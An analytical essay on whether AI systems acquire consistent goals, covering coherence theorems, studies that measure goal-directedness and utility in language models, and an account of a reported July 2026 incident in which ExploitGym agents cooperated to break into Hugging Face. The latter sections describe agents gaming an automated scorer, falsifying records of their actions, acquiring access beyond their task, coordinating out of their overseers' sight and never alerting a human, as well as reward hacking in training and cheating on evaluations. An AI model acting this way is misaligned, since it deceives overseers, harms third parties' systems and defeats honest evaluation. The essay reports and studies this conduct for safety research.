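In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's reviewer accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand" that puts their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If steering is half of the definition, a more intelligent AI may seem bound to be better at steering, even if it has only become better at predicting text.

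Like the similar complaint about the 2008 definition, this one leaves the argument intact, because the argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence." Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to think of "artificial prediction and steering" instead, and their reasoning about obstacles and rewards doesn't mention intelligence. But the review is right that progress in prediction is not automatically evidence of progress in steering, so their argument depends on that reasoning being correct.

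*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* endorses the division between prediction and steering, and argues that there is plenty of room to keep improving prediction. This isn't reassuring, because companies already train models to succeed at long tasks as well, to meet customer demand.

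## Language models tested for consistent goals

In 2008 Roko, who doubted that his own mind was an optimization process, raised a second objection in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He agreed that an ideal utility maximizer would not knowingly change its utility function, but he had seen no evidence that other minds turn into maximizers when they modify themselves. A pencil balanced on its point stays there if nothing touches it, but a fallen pencil doesn't stand back up. Likewise, a mind that is already a maximizer might stay one even if other minds don't tend to become maximizers.

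If Roko was right, an AI could become far more capable without acquiring a definite target. Some people have answered him with a theoretical argument that goals become more consistent as competence grows. Others have tested whether this is true of language models.

### Loops and gaps

The theoretical argument for expecting AI systems to have consistent goals is that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. A woman whose preferences among fruit run in a circle can pay three pennies in trades and end up with the apple she started with. She could keep the money if she ranked the fruit consistently. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove such faults from itself, and the people who train an AI have a similar reason to correct them. Grace, in an essay for AI Impacts, calls this a "force" for goal-directed behaviour, but that doesn't establish how strongly it affects any particular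 system.

A bolder version of the argument uses mathematics. In this version, a strategy is "dominated" if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility.

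In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied the first premise. His *There are no coherence theorems* goes through the theorems that people cite and reports what each of them states. The best known is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, by which we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
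- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments do show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but they put no limits on what the agent prefers. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traced the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which in his view overlooked completeness and continuity.

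An agent can violate completeness even though it always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If the extra dollar makes no difference, the agent has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

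An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money. Suppose it can have the egg and a dollar, but gives them up for the album. Someone then offers it the egg alone in exchange for the album, and it accepts. It has lost a dollar, although it knew about both offers beforehand. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He proved that following the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

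The proviso about transitivity matters for the woman with the fruit, who prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana and an apple to a cherry. Thornley's policy would forbid her to take the cherry, because she has already given up an apple, which she likes better. But she prefers the cherry to the banana in her hand, so she can stop losing money only by acting against one of her preferences. The risk of losing money is therefore a reason to get rid of loops in preferences, but not gaps.

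Thornley's policy also makes an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar act as if it preferred the album to the egg, though it had no such preference before. An agent that has turned down many things might therefore look more like a maximizer than it did at first.

This is compatible with Shah's proof that every behaviour maximizes some utility function. Shah's function can score the act of choosing, including what the agent turned down earlier, while Thornley asks whether a utility function over the options alone can reproduce the agent's preferences. Some readers thought Thornley had set too high a standard for a coherence theorem. They took such theorems to claim only that an agent that avoids a particular way of harming itself has a particular kind of consistency. That is true, but it doesn't show that the agent is a maximizer unless there is a separate reason to think its preferences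 are complete.

Roko's 2008 comments suggest where gaps might come from. He thought a growing mind would soon outgrow any fixed list of possible states of the world. A mind that has just discovered a new kind of outcome may not yet have a view on how it compares with the old ones.

### A mouse and its cheese

Theory therefore leaves it open whether capable systems will have one stable target. To test real systems, researchers first needed to measure how well a goal explains what something does. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which they called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It works roughly as follows:

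1. Choose a utility function that might describe the agent's goal.
2. For every level of expected utility that the agent could reach, find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a model of an agent with that goal at each level of competence.
3. Take the model that best predicts what the agent does, and measure how much better it predicts than a model in which all actions are equally likely.

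For example, a mouse at a fork might be able to smell which side has cheese. If it always goes to the cheese, the goal "get the cheese" predicts every choice, which is 1 bit per choice better than guessing, so the mouse scores 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese nine times out of ten, it scores 0.53 bits, and if it chooses at random, it scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its choices just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged that some people would prefer a negative score here.

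Like Yudkowsky's bits, these measure how unlikely a success is to be an accident, but they are based on how predictable the choices are rather than how rare the outcome is. The result also depends on which goals we allow. If we allowed Shah's function, which rewards an agent for doing exactly what it does, it would predict the mouse perfectly, whatever the mouse did.

### Doing as well as one can

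A mouse that has lost its sense of smell scores zero however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that measures of this kind don't separate goal-directedness from ability. They defined it instead as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is:

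GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Their experiments used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure each block any number of times. Each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the model could reduce the error by averaging several measurements. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

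Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and the best two make 17 cm. A model that can measure perfectly but builds 16.5 cm towers scores 0.75 for goal-directedness. A model that measures badly, and could reach 16 cm at best, scores 1 if it gets there, so it counts as more goal-directed even though its towers are shorter.

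In a second task, the model had to sort blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, which tests whether it will think hard. In a third, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random move would replace the one it chose and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would interrupt it. The last task combined all these demands. In spring 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

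No model was fully goal-directed on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was within the margin of error. Models often took too few measurements, even though the same models could measure well when that was the whole task. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Scores were fairly consistent from task to task.

Everitt and colleagues present this as a question of motivation, but the result could also reflect weak planning, which is a matter of ability. A model may measure carefully when told to measure, yet fail to realise that a larger task depends on careful measurement. The researchers checked that they were not just seeing models get worse as texts get longer, but their method can only correct for skills they thought to test separately. They also had to leave out models trained to reason at length, which often made up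 the results of their own actions, so the findings provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

The researchers set the goal, so this measure also doesn't show which goals a model has of its own. A high score means that the model pursues whatever goal it receives. The researchers didn't assume that a higher score is better. A good employee makes money for the firm but leaves some abilities unused, such as the ability to commit fraud.

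*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise begins with ordinary tests of ability, so as not to mistake incompetence for the lack of a goal. When the researchers then changed the agent's surroundings, it coped well with changes that left a task equally hard, as rotating a maze by 90 degrees would, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal. But harder tasks affected it, as did irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

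They also used probes, small programs trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity, to check whether the network held information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. This could help distinguish an agent that loses track of its goal from one that remembers the goal but fails to reach it, which look the same from outside. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, so the behavioural tests are still needed to establish that the agent has a goal.

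### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have preferences of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked each question repeatedly, swapping the order of the options in case a model favoured the one it saw first.

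They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome a range of utilities, in the form of a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the one with the higher mean 84% of the time.

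The fit improved as models became more capable, which the researchers judged by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples of outcomes formed loops like the woman's three fruits, whereas a quarter would if a model answered at random. The value larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

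This result counts as real by Yudkowsky's compression test, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the fitted function needs only 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome.

But a model's answers can fit a short description without the model pursuing what it describes. A program that always chose the option with more letters would also have no loops in its choices, but it wouldn't have the goal of making sentences longer. The answers also don't test completeness in Thornley's sense. Mazeika and colleagues counted a model's preferences as more complete when it answered more decisively, but a model that can only answer A or B can't report a gap in its preferences.

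Some of the preferences were alarming. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This fits Omohundro's claim that an agent will protect its goals, though the researchers said the result didn't show that current models resist such changes.

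Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o. When they gave it four possible answers, each favouring one of the two countries, it preferred some countries to others, as before. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that for every pair. They concluded that the model had constructed its answers to suit the format rather than revealing a settled preference.

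Their other experiments support this suspicion. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, sometimes reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, the models rated cover letters differently when they had to give reasons first, or when they played a career coach rather than a hiring manager.

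The two findings about GPT-4o can both be correct, because someone with a slight bias may say he has no favourite but always pick the same side when forced to choose. A slight bias can also produce an exchange rate of ten lives to one under the method used. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. Suppose a is the same for two countries and b differs by 0.46. If the model's choices depend heavily on the number of lives, with a equal to 2, the exchange rate is about 1.26 lives to one. If they depend on it only a little, with a equal to 0.2, the same bias gives a rate of ten to one. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that the number of people at stake had little effect on the model's choices.

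Khan and colleagues did not test this, because they did not calculate exchange rates. They also accepted that a model's preferences may be stable in particular circumstances. Thornley's dollar suggests a further experiment, which would add a few lives to one side of the choice and keep "No preference" available. A model that valued all lives equally would then choose the larger number. If it kept answering "No preference", it might have a gap in its preferences, or it might only have learned that this is the polite answer.

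### Crows, companies and language models

Other researchers doubted that greater ability brings consistency. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed a "hot mess" theory, in which agents behave less coherently as they grow more intelligent. He noted that people are the cleverest animals, yet constantly sabotage themselves.

He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances, all with a PhD or working toward one. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, well-known people, other organisms and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six by coherence, which he described as how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour. Nobody did both rankings, and he did not tell them his hypothesis.

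The raters who judged coherence gave lower rankings to the entities that other raters thought more intelligent, and this was true among living things, institutions and AI models. At the same level of intelligence, they judged AI models much less coherent than living creatures. The raters agreed well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so those judging coherence may have interpreted the question differently.

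Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and suggested that it might mislead, since a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because it does many more things and we understand them less well. In a discussion of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter added that the list of institutions was probably biased, because people remember institutions that are clever or well run and forget those that are neither. Among the institutions they remember, the less clever ones will therefore tend to be well run, even if the two qualities are unrelated among institutions in general.

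He also saw that a less coherent agent can still be more effective. An agent's achievements depend roughly on its total ability multiplied by the share it applies consistently. An agent that consistently applies half of its 10 units of ability uses 5, while one that applies only a fifth of its 100 units uses 20. So even if the survey's findings about coherence were correct, it wouldn't follow that intelligent machines steer the future less.

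### Systematic and random mistakes

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced the raters with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same task many times and split their mistakes into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average. The researchers compared bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal and variance to an industrial accident.

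In their coding experiments, models had to fix faults in software, and the researchers recorded which tests each repair passed. Suppose a model passes a test in 27 of 30 runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the model's average score is 0.9 and its error is 0.1. The bias part of that error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the variance part is 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of the error, so the error-incoherence is 90%. If the model had passed only 3 runs, the figure would be 10%. For any single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it shows whether a model fails some of them every time or all of them occasionally.

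The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at a question. The researchers reported three main patterns:

- **Length.** Models were more error-incoherent on questions that took them longer to reason about. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers divided the attempts at each single question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more error-incoherent, though about equally accurate.
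- **Size and difficulty.** Larger Qwen3 models were less error-incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest they were about the same or more so, but this trend was noisy.
- **Correction.** When the researchers averaged E answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same.

The result about length is the most solid, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. A model may instead reason longer on attempts where it has already become confused.

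The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 adjustable values to 5 million, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it steadily over many steps.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the small networks had no wrong goal. According to the critic who wrote it, their bias came from a lack of ability, so the experiment reveals little about what a very capable machine would want. The critic also thought the paper had overemphasized the exceptions to its results on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell as the models grew larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

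The critic's best argument was that the fraction doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of a millionth would be 99.9% error-incoherent although it almost never made a mistake, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. Someone from the paper's side replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They promised a revision and conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on its conference page has "incoherence" where the later version has "error-incoherence".

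Hägele and colleagues also had a general reason to expect erratic AI. A language model producing text traces a path through a space of possible states, and systems that do this while optimizing one fixed objective are extremely rare. But the critic, quoting an answer from Claude, pointed out that systems that write grammatical English are extremely rare too. Companies train their models rather than picking them at random, and training is an optimization process, so the rarity of a result doesn't make it unlikely.

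The researchers were less optimistic about models trained on the wrong objective. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the models had been trained toward roughly the right objective. The researchers expected that if the objective were wrong, the consistent part of the error would dominate as models improved, because better models would pursue that objective more accurately. They therefore recommended more work on specifying goals.

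### Different kinds of consistency

The studies seem to disagree about whether abler models are more consistent, but they compared different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | Predictions with and without a goal | The goal predicts the behaviour |
| Everitt and colleagues | Performance on a task and measured skills | The model uses the abilities it has |
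| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between many pairs of outcomes | One ranking fits the choices |
| Khan and colleagues | The same question in different formats | The answers depend on the format |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts at the same task | Failures vary from one attempt to the next |

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o. It ranked outcomes consistently enough to fit a utility function, showed no preferences between countries when it could decline to choose, and performed below its own abilities when building towers. These results are compatible, because a model can have stable preferences about outcomes without acting on them, or work hard toward a user's goal without having preferences of its own.

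A player can have high error-incoherence and still have a goal. If Kasparov beat a certain opponent in 95 games out of 100 and we counted any other result as an error, his error-incoherence would be 95%, even though he was clearly playing to win. Someone who resigned every game on the first move would have an error-incoherence of zero.

Erratic behaviour still limits what a system can do. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task if any mistake is fatal. An agent that notices a failed step and tries again can be unreliable at every step and still reach its target, as Flint's builders do when someone knocks down their wall. Hägele and colleagues pointed out that an agent often can't undo its actions in the real world, so how much its mistakes matter depends on whether the task allows another attempt.

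These studies also didn't test Roko's question directly, because no model in them modified itself. They compared models that companies had trained separately, and each company decided which faults to correct. Customers will pay for an agent that finishes its work, but they have no obvious reason to pay for one that ranks every possible future. Training could therefore make models better at pursuing the goals they receive while leaving large gaps in any preferences of their own.

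## The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The laboratory tests of consistency in language models mostly used short tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill, and some worked on it for days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for. Their behaviour is useful evidence about Yudkowsky's definition because they acted on real computers, met real obstacles and left a record of their reasoning.

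OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This model had also taken part in the break-in, though an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and they could check only some of its work. The following account of the agents' motives therefore rests partly on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries. OpenAI could also remove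 non-public information from METR's report.

### A test with impossible tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is told of one weakness in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI meant to keep each agent isolated from the others and from the open internet. It also switched off some of the safeguards that limit hacking by its public models, to measure the agents' full hacking ability.

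Some of the tasks had no solution. The people who made the test estimated that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken through the named weakness, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

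At first, most of the messages were about solving the tasks properly, though the agents weren't supposed to be working together. But they soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. The agents didn't submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not included this check.

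The agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool a check that didn't exist. Some tried to alter the programs they had to break, some to falsify the record of their own actions, and some to tamper with the scoring. One agent with a large budget organised much of the work. It had the same task as the agent that started the message board, and had received that agent's notes. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

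The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours joined in. Early the next day, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something external ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. METR found that the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer by then.

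### Which preferences fit?

To apply Yudkowsky's definition, an observer has to infer a preference ordering from what the agents did. OpenAI wanted them to solve each task by the permitted route or fail honestly, but only their early actions fit that ordering. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that told one.

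If the agents had only wanted the flag, they would have stopped within hours. They also don't seem to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using its stolen access.

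The ordering that best fits the agents' behavior puts passing the automated scorer first. It explains why they held back a correct answer, why they falsified records, and why they tried hard to deceive the scorer but only rarely seemed to think about deceiving people.

METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour supports this. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's report, like Fortune's in July, says the agents were looking for solutions. METR admits that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classification in detail. The disagreement matters little for the ordering, since an agent would want either the scorer or the solutions in order to pass.

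Some agents gave up their own chances to help others, which a wish to pass doesn't explain. Several experiments on the scorer were likely to ruin the test for whichever agent ran them. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to take part because it had already seen its flag and expected to fail the imaginary check. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

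Another agent, which had invented this kind of experiment, backed out of its own. It estimated that the experiment had under a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's submission. Both decisions are consistent with an agent ranking its own pass first and other agents' passes second.

This account easily passes Yudkowsky's compression test, since one sentence explains the general direction of more than a thousand very long transcripts. By his measure of power, however, an agent that distinguishes only between passing and failing scores zero bits when it fails, because every possible outcome is at least as good. Many of the agents may therefore have scored zero by their own ranking of outcomes while gaining control of parts of another company's systems. Like the AI that builds a Dyson sphere to make sure of one coin, they had effects far larger than their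 scores.

Yudkowsky's definition also requires breadth and efficiency. The agents did well on breadth. Besides hacking, they set up teams with owners and vetoes, invented a signature system after one agent accidentally impersonated another, and tried to forecast when their machines would restart, though several forecasts were wrong. They did badly on efficiency, because hundreds of agents worked for days to get around an obstacle that one correct belief would have removed. In the terms of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they put a lot of effort into steering but predicted badly.

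### Whose goal was it?

The agents got the goal of passing from the test, but they pursued it in a way that OpenAI had ruled out. Yudkowsky warns of this kind of near miss in his argument about targets. It is harder to say whether the goal belonged to each agent, to the group or to the model they all ran on.

There is a good case for the group. Flint would treat the agents and their message board as one system and ask whether it recovers from disturbances. When an agent's budget ran low, it could pass its notes to another agent, and the work continued. The group also lost an earlier message board when OpenAI moved to a clean system on 6 July, and two days later new agents built a replacement by a different method.

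But the agents that built the replacement had no memory of the old board. OpenAI reports that the internal model had been trained while agents were using such boards, so part of what survived the clean-up was in the model's weights. This explanation requires only a model that tends to do the same thing in the same situation, not a group with a goal.

### A habit from training

OpenAI's report gives several examples of how training could have produced this tendency. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the model was rewarded in cases like this too. OpenAI searched the records of training runs that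 led to the internal model and found that cheating and this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

Similarly, OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, but in rare cases agents in training also improvised their own communication channels, and training reinforced this.

On this reading, the agents had learned to look for unintended tools and for other agents when a task was blocked. If so, the trouble should have occurred mostly on tasks where they got stuck. The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

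Some of the agents' behavior looks more like habit than planning. METR found that agents often joined the attack with no clear idea how it would help them, hoping to find something interesting. Many joined existing teams without much thought. They falsified records of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

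Other details fit an optimizer. The agent that backed out of its experiment was comparing probabilities. The organiser ran several lines of work at once, and seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after its search there found no connection to the test. Of the 100 agents that METR analysed, 66 were interested in gaining shared infrastructure or access in general, as Omohundro's argument about resources would lead us to expect. A fixed habit would also be unlikely to produce a new filing system or a scheme for signatures.

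One OpenAI result seems to favour the habit explanation. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A strong goal of passing shouldn't disappear so easily. But the new instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, so if the model takes its target from its instructions, they may have changed that target. The weakness of this explanation is that the original instructions had also ruled out other methods, and the agents had looked for ways around them.

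The two readings are partly compatible, because steering toward a target depends largely on a habit of finding another way when the first is blocked. The optimizer reading better predicts what an agent does once it is working on a task it can't solve, while the habit reading better predicts which tasks and settings produce the behaviour. The readings would predict different behaviour if somebody told the agents that their scores no longer counted. An optimizer that aimed only to pass would stop, but an agent acting from habit might go on probing.

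METR couldn't try this on the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that investigations of such incidents should examine the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. Its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the question about training, so the evidence for the habit comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the agents in the test, but it also blames its own training in the report, which makes that part easier to believe.

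### Eleven hours or 270

Other evidence from the same months makes it harder to say how long these systems can pursue a goal. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task would take a person, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model runs for 11 hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

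GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
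| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models and did not believe it could fully automate AI research.

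The first and last rows use different preference orderings. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does what the testers wanted, while counting it as success measures how well it gets a passing result by any route. The second estimate is at least 24 times the first. Yudkowsky's formula requires choosing a preference ordering before measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol can steer. METR added that the amount of cheating can also depend on the prompts and the wording of a task, so the target again looks less like a fixed property of the model.

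In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described this as a step toward the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that, in OpenAI's results for the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations and fixed technical problems, and did little high-level planning.

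This is fairly good evidence that agents often didn't finish a day's work alone, but it doesn't show why people stepped in. Someone may have helped a stuck agent or changed their mind about what they wanted. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often an agent kept pursuing the wrong result until somebody stopped it.

The agents in July kept going for days without human help, but they worked together. A quarter of the 100 agents that METR analysed joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. METR also thought the group had reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a very long run. The incident is therefore stronger evidence of sustained pursuit of a goal by the group than by any single agent in it.
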